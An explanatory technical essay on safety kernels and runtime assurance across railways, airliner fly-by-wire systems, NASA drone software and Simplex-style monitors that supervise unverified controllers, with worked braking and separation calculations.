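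Door opening keeps the strictest rate because the existing barriers check the train's speed but not its location. The train's control and monitoring computer blocks the doors while the train is running, allows their release only below 3 kilometres per hour, and cuts the motors while any door is open. A train that has stopped one carriage short of the platform passes all these checks, and passengers could step out onto the track. The analysts propose that train protection also verify the train's alignment with the platform, a barrier they mark as "not already existing".

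Excessive pulling force is another gap, because it can break a train apart even when the train is within the speed limit. The safety team proposed that the train's control computer monitor the force. The designers replied that every automated train would have train protection, and that the driving software would receive information about the freight. The safety team answered that train protection can cut the motors, but asked which system would detect the excessive force. They added that giving information to the driving software offers no protection if that software has failed.

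A stopped train is not always safe in an emergency. Under the existing rules, if a passenger pulls the alarm and the driver does not acknowledge it within ten seconds, the train brakes. Without a driver, the alarm could go to a control centre, but the train may be out of radio contact, and automatic braking could stop it in a tunnel or with a fire on board. A burning train may need to reach a station or rescue point before it stops, so someone or something has to keep driving it, which a kernel that can only stop the train cannot do. The analysts leave open whether the driving module should become safety relevant or the processing module should take over.

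Some of the lenient figures look fragile. Foreste and Viacava count both existing and proposed barriers in the final rates. For stopping at the intended location, the only barrier they list is the platform check, which does not exist yet. They also assume that every barrier is fully independent of the three modules, and they exclude sabotage, remote driving and the detection of obstacles by cameras and other sensors. They claim that train protection fully controls excessive speed, but a footnote says this holds only if its input data are correct.

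R2DATO suggests three ways to keep the driving module at the lowest grade: document any existing barriers that the analysis missed, add new independent ones, or have the processing module supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs. An earlier project had identified safety problems with the driving module in an older version of the specification. The designers and safety experts had little contact, and some of the problems remained in the version R2DATO analysed.

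### When trains report their own position

The junction's interlocking gets its facts from equipment on the track, so a train does not have to report anything. This limits capacity, because a section counts as occupied from end to end even if the train is about to leave it. With moving block, trains report their positions by radio, and a control centre lets each train run up to a point just behind the one ahead. If the train ahead reports its front at position $x$ and has length $L$, the next train may go no further than

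$$x - L - e - s$$

where $e$ is the largest error in the reported position and $s$ is a safety distance. Suppose the front is at 12,000 metres, the train is 400 metres long, the error is at most 30 metres and the safety distance is 100 metres. The following train's limit is then 11,470 metres.

The kernel now has to calculate with measured quantities, each of which can be wrong in ways that "J is occupied" cannot. If the last few wagons break away, the kernel can no longer work out where the obstruction begins from the train's front position and original length, and the limit it calculates may lie beyond the stranded wagons. A track circuit would detect those wagons without a message. In moving block, the train must confirm with every position report that it is still complete. A late report is less of a problem, since the train ahead has normally moved further on by the time the report arrives.

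Metro lines already run with moving block. Ter Beek and colleagues report that it has not yet been deployed on main lines covered by ETCS because of safety concerns about doing without track circuits and the difficulty of computing a train's exact position. In 2023, European rules merged the main features of ETCS Level 3, the standard for moving block, into Level 2, but moving block on main lines is still in trials.

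Satellite positioning would reduce the need for trackside equipment, but proofs would have to rely on a weaker assumption about position error. A satellite receiver supplies a position, an error bound, and a maximum probability that the true error exceeds the bound. If the formula uses that bound as $e$, engineers have to calculate a risk instead of proving a yes-or-no property, because the true error may be larger than $e$.

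*Guidelines For The Design Of Railway Infrastructure And Rolling Stock*, from Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, calls for the integrity of the train location system to be consistent with the overall safety of the signalling system. With moving block, this requirement extends to the positioning equipment and completeness detector on every train that uses the line.

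## Separating the kernel in an aircraft

An aircraft in flight has no fail-safe state, so its flight control system cannot withhold commands when in doubt, as an interlocking can. The system must keep flying the aircraft from take-off until landing, if necessary with fewer sensors and a simpler program.

The certification rules for the Airbus A330 required that any failure preventing "continued safe flight and landing" be extremely improbable, which the accompanying guidance defined as less than once in $10^9$ flight hours. *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes the rules and the resulting design in unusual detail.

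*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a paper by three Airbus engineers (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006), divides the problem into safety, meaning the system must not send erroneous signals, and availability, meaning it must keep working. An aircraft needs both because sending no commands can be as deadly as sending wrong ones.

### From the sidestick to the tail

The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, which means that computers and electrical signals replace most of the mechanical links between the pilots' controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Suppose a pilot pulls back on the sidestick to raise the nose:

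1. The sidestick sends an electrical signal to the flight control computers. When the autopilot is flying, its computer sends the demand instead.
2. One of three primary computers, the master, combines the demand with measurements of the aircraft's speed, angle and motion. It uses a set of formulas called a control law to work out how far each surface should move.
3. If the aircraft is close to a limit, such as the angle at which the wing stalls, the control law adds a protective order to the pilot's order.
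4. The master sends the result to whichever computers are driving the surfaces, and they send signals to the hydraulic actuators.
5. Sensors measure how far each surface has moved, and the computers correct any difference.

Two secondary computers can also drive some of the surfaces. The measurements come from three air data and inertial reference units, each with its own sensors.

The flight control computers occupy the same place as an interlocking, since the pilots' and autopilot's commands reach most of the surfaces only through them. Unlike an interlocking, which does not have to drive the trains, these computers also have to calculate every movement of the surfaces, many times a second. The part that enforces limits is therefore mixed in with much software that only flies the aircraft.

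### Command and monitor channels

Each of the five computers has two channels with separate processors, memories and power supplies. The command channel calculates what to do. The monitor channel repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the results differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the computer stops performing the task and another takes over. For the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, the order is primary computer 1, primary 2, secondary 1, secondary 2.

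A disagreement does not reveal which channel is wrong, but the design doesn't require that information. The pair turns a wrong command into a missing one, which a spare computer can supply. On the A340-600, a related aircraft, four computers can control pitch and one is enough. Traverse and colleagues note that three would have met the safety objectives. The fourth allows an airline to take off with one computer out of order.

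Spare computers, like separately written versions of a program, help only if they do not all fail together. During one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the heat disabled both of the computers that normally control the elevators and ailerons, because a batch contained a component with the wrong temperature range. During an A340 flight, a fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. Airbus had given the secondary computers different hardware and software for such cases, and Traverse and colleagues regard the two flights as proof that this was worthwhile.

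The two channels within a computer also run different software, written by separate teams. But according to the ATSB, the teams worked from the same specification, and both channels receive data from the same air data units. If the specification contains a mistake, or a sensor outputs a plausible but wrong value, the two channels can produce the same wrong command.

### Falling back to simpler laws

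When too many sensors or computers fail, the A330 switches to a control law that needs less information. The Boeing 777 has a similar sequence, which the Boeing engineer Bartley describes in *Boeing B-777* (2001).

| Level | Airbus A330 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | Normal law, with all protections | Normal mode, with all protections |
| Reduced | Alternate law, without stall protection and with some other protections changed | Secondary mode, without protections |
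| Simplest | Direct law, in which surfaces move in proportion to the pilot's controls | Direct mode, in which the pilot's signals bypass the primary computers |

An interlocking becomes more restrictive when a track circuit fails, but an aircraft's computers become more permissive when air data fail, because a protection that acts on bad data is more dangerous than no protection. The A330 then relies on a stall warning and the pilots' response to it. This fallback keeps the aircraft controllable but gives up part of the safety property, on the assumption that a competent pilot is available to maintain that part instead.

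The two manufacturers chose different ways to detect a faulty computer. The 777 has three primary computers, each with three computing lanes, so nine lanes do the same calculation. Within each computer, two lanes can outvote a faulty third. Each computer then compares its command with those of the other two and sends out the middle value. If two of the three values are within some error $e$ of the correct value, so is the middle value, because it is either one of those two or lies between them.

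*Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triplication throughout the aircraft, covering computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. Four mainly analogue units drive the actuators. As a last resort, these units can operate in direct mode, taking the pilots' signals without using the primary computers. Pilots can select this mode with a switch if they distrust the computers.

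Choosing the middle value works only while at least two inputs are good. The A330 uses it for most air data but not for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two of the three angle-of-attack sensors are close together on the right side of the fuselage, and when the aircraft flies slightly sideways they can both be wrong in the same way. The middle value would then be one of the two wrong readings. Airbus used a more elaborate rule instead, which made the stall protection depend on more complicated software.

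### When the protection is the hazard

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely, and envelope protection is software that keeps it there. The A330's angle of attack is typically 2 to 3 degrees in cruise. If the master computer's value for this angle exceeds a limit, the computer moves the elevators to push the nose down. A separate function, which counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed, responds to the same value. In the cruise conditions that ATSB examined, the two functions together could move the elevators 10 degrees nose-down, out of a maximum of 15. When both act at full strength, the pilot's sidestick may have no effect on pitch.

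The crew need the software to push the nose down if the wing is about to stall. If the sensor reading is wrong, the software pitches a healthy aircraft towards the ground, which can injure or kill people.

Airbus's safety assessment, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, considered angle-of-attack values that were too low and values that were too high. Low values could leave a stall unopposed, and high values could cause a "runaway" of the protection that the crew could not counteract. Airbus's engineers classed the runaway as hazardous, one level below catastrophic, and set a target of less than one occurrence in $10^9$ flight hours. The only cause they identified was two air data units giving wrong values at the same time, but a single faulty unit caused a runaway on Qantas flight 72 in 2008.

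The design included limits on the damage. If the angle used by the computers falls outside the range from −10 to +30 degrees, the system switches to alternate law and the stall protection stops. Below 500 feet, the value must stay above the limit for 2 seconds before the stall protection acts. The other function works only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted, so it should not act during an approach. These conditions reduce the risk of a false dive when the aircraft has the least height to recover, but they also delay the response to a real stall. A wrong value of 26 degrees still passes the range check, because the aircraft could reach that angle in a real emergency.

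Boeing instead lets pilots override the 777's protection. Bartley distinguishes envelope limiting, which stops a pilot from going beyond a limit, from envelope protection in a narrower sense, which only discourages it. On the 777, the control wheel becomes much heavier as the aircraft approaches its maximum bank angle, and the control column becomes heavier outside the permitted speeds. A pilot who applies enough force can still exceed these limits. This lets the crew override a protection that is acting on bad data, but it also lets a mistaken crew fly into a stall. The 777's protection does not meet the definition of a safety kernel because it does not enforce its limits against the pilots.

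Airbus's approach relies more on sensors and Boeing's more on pilots, and neither is obviously right. In *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, a set of slides from a May 2026 meeting, Traverse (2026) identifies the limitation of pilot authority and the use of software in critical applications as the two disruptive features of the A320's fly-by-wire system. Traverse also lists later safety functions, including runway overrun protection, an automatic emergency descent, and an autopilot linked to the collision-warning system. As such functions become able to do more on their own, more depends on the data they receive.

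### What is small enough to prove

Some parts of a fly-by-wire system are good candidates for proof. Choosing a middle value takes a few lines of code, and its correctness argument fits in a paragraph. Four computers that take over the elevators in a set order, each either working or failed, give only 16 combinations. A prover can check that exactly one computer is in charge in the 15 where at least one works. The proof becomes harder once it includes delays, because two computers might briefly act as if in charge at the same time. Direct law is also simple, since it needs little more than the positions of the controls and surfaces.

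Researchers attempted such proofs early on. The 1978 paper *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* presents SIFT, an aircraft computer that uses software to tolerate hardware faults, and devotes a section to proving it correct.

Proving that an aircraft does not stall in normal law would require a model of the aerodynamics, actuators, weather and sensors as well as the program, because a stall depends on how air flows over the wing. Airbus's simulator for the A330 and A340 flight controls had several hundred inputs, including weight, wind and turbulence. Airbus told the ATSB that testing every combination was not practical, and it relied on reviews, simulation, ground rigs and flight tests. In 2006 Traverse and colleagues wrote that they used formal proofs only "on a very limited basis". They expected to use more, because Airbus specifies these computers in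 a graphical language whose symbols have exact definitions.

A verified kernel for an existing airliner would therefore cover the machinery that selects and compares commands much more easily than the protection passengers would most want proved. NASA researchers had more freedom because they could help define the safety property before anyone built the system.

### DAIDALUS: choosing a property that can be proved

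Pilots must see other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them, but the American regulations give no distance. A drone has nobody on board to judge the distance, so its software needs a number. Dutle (2024), in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, recounts how a panel of experts considered several definitions, at first using experiments and pilots' experience. NASA's researchers then wrote down the properties a good definition should have and used PVS, a program for writing specifications and checking proofs about them, to prove or disprove these properties for the candidates.

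The simplest definition would be a minimum distance. Take two aircraft at the same height, and let $\mathbf{s}$ be the position of one relative to the other and $\mathbf{v}$ its relative velocity. If neither turns or changes speed, they are closest after

$$t = -\frac{\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the other aircraft is 9,000 metres ahead and 300 metres to one side, and the gap ahead is closing at 150 metres per second. The two aircraft will be closest after 60 seconds, when they are 300 metres apart. If they are required to stay at least 1,200 metres apart, they will be too close from about 52 to 68 seconds from now.

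Swapping the two aircraft reverses both $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, which leaves $t$ unchanged, so both aircraft get the same answer. The distance shrinks until the closest approach and grows afterwards, so there is only one period of danger and it includes the closest approach. The definition that the panel adopted also uses vertical separation and time thresholds, which make such facts much less obvious. The NASA team proved these properties for several variants of it:

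- Both aircraft calculate the same well-clear status.
- If neither aircraft manoeuvres, there is at most one period in which they are not well clear, so an alert does not disappear and then come back.
- If neither aircraft manoeuvres, that period includes the closest approach, so an alert does not vanish before the aircraft are nearest to each other.
- Smaller thresholds produce a smaller protected volume inside the larger one, so alerts become more severe in order.

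NASA built the DAIDALUS software library on this definition. It predicts when two aircraft will stop being well clear, marks the headings, speeds and altitudes that would lead to a conflict, and assigns an alert level. Dutle lists three results about these functions. The predicted period contains exactly the times at which the aircraft would be too close on their projected paths. A manoeuvre marked as free of conflict remains so throughout the software's lookahead period. The software issues an alert exactly when its guidance marks the current course as one to avoid.

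NASA notes that DAIDALUS appears in an appendix to DO-365, the American detect-and-avoid standard for drones, published by the aviation standards body RTCA. The proofs cover a mathematical model, not the Java and C++ versions that users run. The researchers compare these versions with the model on a set of demanding test cases, which gives weaker evidence than a proof of the code.

All three results also depend on the traffic data. If the other aircraft in the example had been 2,000 metres to one side, the software would have correctly predicted no conflict on the present courses, but the aircraft could still create one by turning towards the drone ten seconds later. The software can recalculate when new data arrive, but the original proof does not guarantee enough time to escape. The basic theorems assume that the reported positions and velocities are accurate. *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation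 and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, 2018) describes a later addition that handles uncertain sensor readings.

Some position errors are too large for an uncertainty margin to cover. Aircraft broadcast their positions in compressed form because each message has only 35 bits for position data. For latitude, the encoding divides the globe into zones about 670 kilometres across, and each message gives the aircraft's place within a zone without identifying the zone. The receiver works out the zone by combining two messages or using an earlier position. The NASA team analysed the published requirements in PVS and found that a receiver could follow them and still choose the wrong zone, placing an aircraft hundreds of miles from its true position. The team then corrected the requirements. Even a collision-avoidance program with a perfect proof would have missed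 a conflict with an aircraft placed in the wrong zone.

### ICAROUS: putting the proved part in control

On its own, DAIDALUS is not a safety kernel. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues (2015), in *DAIDALUS*, designed it to inform remote pilots, who can ignore it. In ICAROUS, a NASA software architecture for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, no pilot has to carry out the advice. Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues (2016), in *ICAROUS*, arrange the decision in four stages:

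1. A verified detector finds a danger, such as an approaching aircraft or the edge of the permitted area.
2. A verified resolver calculates the ranges of manoeuvres that would avoid it.
3. An optimiser chooses the manoeuvre that best suits the mission. It may be too complex to verify.
4. A verified check confirms that the chosen manoeuvre meets the safety criteria.

If the optimiser fails to find an answer, the resolver still supplies a correct manoeuvre, though perhaps an inefficient one. Much like the dispatcher's computer at a junction, the optimiser can waste time or battery power but should not be able to choose an unsafe course. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, explain that ICAROUS also ignores the outputs of the mission software, which might be inspecting a power line, until ICAROUS has resolved every conflict.

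Unlike an interlocking, the resolver must also handle conflicts that are already unavoidable, perhaps because another aircraft has turned sharply. The safety property will then fail whatever the drone does, so the software searches for manoeuvres that restore safe separation as quickly as possible while keeping the risk of collision low. A kernel needs such recovery rules when it has no safe stopped state.

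Flight termination is an option for a small drone but not for an airliner. Consiglio and colleagues pair ICAROUS with an independent system, SAFEGUARD, which terminates the flight if the drone is about to leave its permitted area or stops responding. This may be acceptable over an empty field, but over a crowd it would endanger the people below.

The guarantees cover only the dangers that the detector can represent. The 2016 version of ICAROUS assumed that the area contained no unexpected trees, birds or people. The verified modules also depend on other software to call them at the right time. In ICAROUS, a module named Cognition does this by checking a list of conditions and running the response with the highest priority. If someone gave "return to the mission" a higher priority than "avoid traffic", the drone could fly into a conflict even if every avoidance algorithm were correct.

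In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz (2024) examined part of this coordinating logic with Spin, a program that explores every behaviour of a finite model. They reproduced a known problem and proposed a correction. To keep the model manageable, they fixed the length of the flight plan and left out the module that monitors traffic, so their analysis did not establish that Cognition always gives way to collision avoidance when it should.

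## Supervising a controller that cannot be verified

In ICAROUS, an unverified optimiser chooses a manoeuvre, and a verified check confirms the choice before the drone acts on it. Some controllers, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle, are harder to check because they issue commands many times a second and nobody can predict them all. Conventional software can also be too new to trust. In April 2026 a YFQ-42, a prototype uncrewed combat aircraft, crashed because of a fault in a newly designed high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

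Runtime assurance is a design in which a trusted monitor watches an unverified controller and replaces or limits its commands before the system can break a safety property. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and has three parts:

- The unverified controller does the everyday work. It may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot.
- The baseline controller is simple and trusted, and takes over when necessary.
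- The decision module monitors the system and determines which controller's commands reach the brakes, motors or control surfaces.

The decision module and baseline controller form the safety kernel. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that verifying the kernel does not get harder as the unverified controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when they change that controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the baseline controller also doesn't need the unverified controller's abilities. A delivery robot's baseline controller, for example, might only brake. The runtime-assurance standard from ASTM, a standards body, describes a similar division between a complex function and a recovery function.

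### When to switch

The decision module has to check whether the system can stay safe, not just whether it is safe now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

Engineers therefore distinguish two sets of states, where a state is a list of the quantities that matter, such as position and speed. The constraint set $C$ contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. The recoverable set $R$ contains every state from which the baseline controller, if it took over immediately, would keep the system in $C$ for ever:

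$$R = \{x : \varphi_b(t, x) \in C \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

Here $\varphi_b(t,x)$ is the state the system reaches after $t$ seconds if it starts in state $x$ and runs under the baseline controller. The speeding car is in $C$ but not in $R$. Better brakes or a baseline controller that could also swerve would make $R$ larger.

Suppose the decision module checks the state every $\tau$ seconds, and a switch takes another $\delta$ seconds to have any effect. In the meantime, the unverified controller might do anything that the machinery allows. The module may therefore leave it in charge only if every state that the system could reach within $\tau + \delta$ seconds is recoverable:

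$$\text{Reach}(x,\, \tau + \delta) \subseteq R$$

The argument for this rule is an induction, much like the one for Ammann's traffic lights. Assume the condition held at the last check. If it holds again now, the unverified controller can keep control until the next check. If it fails, the module switches, and the baseline controller gains control no more than $\tau + \delta$ seconds after the last check. The system is then still in $R$, so the baseline controller can keep it safe. The only other requirement is that the condition holds at the start.

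This rule accounts for every possible command. A less cautious module predicts the next state under the command that the unverified controller has proposed, and accepts the command if that state is recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to test this. The module can check whether the state lies in a region that engineers calculated in advance. This is fast, but for a complicated system the engineers may only be able to find a region much smaller than $R$. Alternatively, the module can simulate the baseline controller from the predicted state until the system reaches a condition known to be safe, such as an aircraft flying in a circle. This usually finds more recoverable states, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

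Designers must also decide when to hand control back. If the module returns control as soon as the state looks safe, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which can wear out actuators and alarm passengers. Many designs therefore keep the baseline controller in charge until the system meets a separate release condition.

### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, and its baseline controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

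$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

A monitor that waited until the wall was 40 metres away would act too late. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, and the unverified controller may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in the meantime. In the worst case, the vehicle only just passes one check and doesn't start braking until 0.4 seconds later. By then it has travelled

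$$20 \times 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.4^2 = 8.16 \text{ metres}$$

and is moving at 20.8 metres per second. From that speed it needs another 43.26 metres to stop, so the monitor must act when the wall is about 51.4 metres away. If the measured position could be wrong by 2 metres, the figure rises to 53.4 metres. In general, with $T = \tau + \delta$, a possible acceleration $a$ and a position error of at most $e$, the unverified controller may stay in charge only while the measured distance $d$ satisfies

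$$d \ge vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b} + e$$

A monitor that ignored the possible acceleration would switch at 48 metres instead of 51.4. Almost all of the 3.4-metre difference comes from having to brake from a higher speed.

The guarantee also depends on the brakes. If a wet road reduced the braking to 4 metres per second squared, a vehicle that needed all 51.4 metres would hit the wall at about 9 metres per second, even though the decision module had followed its rule exactly.

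### NASA's proof for a black-box controller

NASA researchers have proved the general scheme in PVS, the prover their colleagues used for DAIDALUS. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) models the whole arrangement as a hybrid program, which combines discrete software steps with continuous physical motion. The paper treats the unverified controller as a black box, so the proof does not depend on how the controller works.

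Their framework uses three conditions. $S$ is the safety property. $M$ is the condition that the monitor checks, and the unverified controller may run only while $M$ passes. $G$ is a condition from which the baseline controller can safely take over. Developers who want to apply the framework to a particular system have three proof obligations:

1. At the start, $S$ is true, and so is at least one of $M$ and $G$.
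2. If the unverified controller starts from a safe state and runs for at most $\tau$ seconds after each successful check, $S$ is still true at the end, and so is at least one of $M$ and $G$.
3. If the baseline controller starts with $G$ true, $S$ stays true however long it runs.

The framework's general theorem then establishes that $S$ always holds. Nobody could meet the second obligation for a controller with unlimited power, because no monitor could keep a vehicle safe if it could jump 100 metres between two checks. Developers must therefore assume a physical limit, such as a maximum acceleration, which they can often justify from the engine's limits rather than from the software.

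Slagel and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that starts from rest in front of a wall. The unverified controller can accelerate it at up to $A$, and the baseline controller brakes at $A$. Suppose the vehicle has 100 metres of usable track and $A$ is 4 metres per second squared. At full acceleration, it reaches the halfway point after 5 seconds at 20 metres per second, and needs the remaining 50 metres to stop. The baseline controller must therefore take over by halfway, and the monitor has to switch before then because the vehicle keeps moving between samples. The proof also requires a limit on the interval between samples, which is 5 seconds with these numbers. Slagel and colleagues discovered the need for this limit while working on the proof.

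A follow-up by the same team, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, applies the framework to three tasks for drones:

| The unverified controller's task | What the baseline controller does | What the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another drone | Brakes to the minimum speed | Sampling at least as often as the time needed to brake from maximum to minimum speed |
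| Fly towards an oncoming drone on the same line | Moves sideways until the two can pass | A sampling interval shorter than the time needed to move sideways by the required separation |
| Fly freely within a circular area | Turns and flies back to the centre | A warning ring at least as wide as the distance flown between samples plus two turning radii |

Suppose two oncoming drones must stay 50 metres apart, each flies at up to 20 metres per second, and the controlled drone can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 5 seconds to move 50 metres sideways. If the monitor samples once a second, the drones could approach each other for 6 seconds at a combined 40 metres per second, covering 240 metres. The baseline controller must therefore take over while they are still 290 metres apart.

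The follow-up also covers handing control back, and one of its rules proves that the system stays safe when this happens. Another proves that the baseline controller can restore the monitor's condition in at least one possible run, but not that it will in every run. The examples leave out actuator delays and sensor errors, and Slagel and colleagues set aside the many difficulties of using runtime assurance in an industrial system.

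### Proving the baseline controller or checking its plan

The hardest part of applying NASA's framework is finding a suitable $G$ and proving that the baseline controller is safe from there. One method uses a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is positive in a safe region and that cannot fall below zero while the baseline controller is in charge. For the braking vehicle, such a function is

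$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

This is the distance that would remain if the vehicle braked immediately. During full braking, $h$ stays constant because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. If the vehicle accelerates instead, $h$ falls. At a speed of 20 metres per second, $h$ initially falls at 28 metres per second and can fall by 11.4 metres over 0.4 seconds. The module must therefore switch before $h$ drops below 11.4 metres, which at this speed means 51.4 metres from the wall, as before.

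*A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* presents an automatic method for deriving switching conditions from such certificates. The method uses a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function's future value from its current rates of change. The researchers tested it on simulated microgrids (small local power networks) whose unverified controllers were neural networks. The system stayed safe even when they attacked the neural controller, and when their model of the grid was approximate with a known error bound. On average, the module switched only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred, so the neural network stayed in control for almost as long as possible.

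Barrier certificates are hard to find for complicated systems, though. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid having to prove anything about the baseline controller in advance. Their design repeats this cycle:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one.
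3. The decision module simulates the plan and checks that it stays safe throughout and ends in a condition that is safe for ever, such as a parked car or aircraft flying away from each other.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

The system is safe as long as it starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one. The baseline controller can produce nonsense without endangering anyone, because the module would reject it and continue with the stored plan.

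A module that rejected every new plan would be safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. Under this theorem, the unverified controller stays in charge the whole time if all its commands are recoverable, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real controllers will rarely meet these conditions, so experiments are needed to measure how often the module intervenes in practice.

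Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters that started at points on a circle and flew towards its centre. The unverified controller sent each aircraft straight across the circle. The baseline controller used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the threshold for a near mid-air collision.

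| Aircraft | Closest distance with the neural networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the neural networks alone were safe but pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft pass closer together and stay nearer to their intended paths. With fifteen, the aircraft circled the centre as if at a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

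In a separate test with twelve simulated robots, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

The drawback of this design is the computing time it needs. On a laptop, the F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. The module makes a decision every two seconds, and in that time a single processor could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for each of fifteen aircraft. The aircraft needed nearly a minute to reach the centre, so a live version would probably require faster or parallel computation. If the checks finished late, the aircraft would remain safe but would spend much of their time following stored plans.

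Both designs depend on a model of how the system moves and on correct measurements. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that if a filter and the planner share a corrupted camera stream, both can fail.

### Recovery deadlines

The braking monitor runs its check ten times a second, whether the wall is 52 metres away or 500. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) proposes calculating in advance how long each check stays valid, so that the scheduler needs only a time limit and not a model of the vehicle. In the braking example, a vehicle 60 metres from the wall has 20 metres to spare, which it could use up in about 0.69 seconds at worst. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, so the check stays valid for about 0.39 seconds.

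*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) requires the baseline controller to return the system to its normal operating region within a set time, without leaving the larger safe region on the way. This is stronger than NASA's regain rule, which only requires that the system recover in some possible run. The method uses several baseline controllers, each designed for a different sampling rate, and switches between them to save computing resources.

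Using several baseline controllers can also enlarge the set of recoverable states, because one controller may be able to recover from a state that another cannot. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses this idea to keep a vehicle within 1 metre of its path. The safety calculation took 0.0281 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case. A guarantee has to use the worst case, which still fits easily into the 50-millisecond control period, but the researchers say the discrepancy needs further investigation.

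*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) takes the logic of the recoverable set furthest. It certifies only the recovery mode and lets a robot's main controller act without restriction as long as a certified switch to that mode remains possible.

### False interventions

Some false interventions come from faulty sensors, but others follow from the worst-case reasoning that makes the guarantee possible. Suppose the unverified controller in the braking example was going to brake at 50 metres. The vehicle would have stopped 4 metres short of the wall, but the monitor still takes over at 53.4 metres because the guarantee can't depend on the controller braking.

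A needless emergency stop in a car can cause a rear-end collision, and a needless intervention in an aircraft can injure people, as the A330's response to false angle-of-attack data showed. Even harmless interventions interrupt the mission and may lead operators to switch the monitor off.

A low error rate per check can still produce many false interventions. A monitor that checks ten times a second and errs once in a million checks will intervene needlessly about every 28 hours.

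Hobbs and colleagues list several ways to measure how intrusive a monitor is. Engineers can record how long the baseline controller is in control, how much the monitor changes each command, how close the system was to danger when the monitor acted, and how large a region the monitor leaves to the unverified controller. A monitor can score well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, a monitor that waits until the last moment intervenes rarely, but may then have to make an abrupt correction.

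In the simulated driving tests of *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), monitors that looked only one or two steps ahead reacted too late to problems, but the rate of false rejections on fault-free drives rose from 0.01 to 0.11 as the horizon grew from one step to six. The researchers preferred four steps, where the rate was 0.08. The evidence for that choice is thin, because the reported success rates are all close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few drives per setting.

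### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best evidence from service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014. Here the unverified controller is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn or become disoriented. The monitor repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if recovery began now, and checks whether it would meet the mapped terrain plus a safety buffer. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

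In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. It credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The F-35 fighter has had the system since 2019. In 2026, the US Navy was preparing to install it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week.

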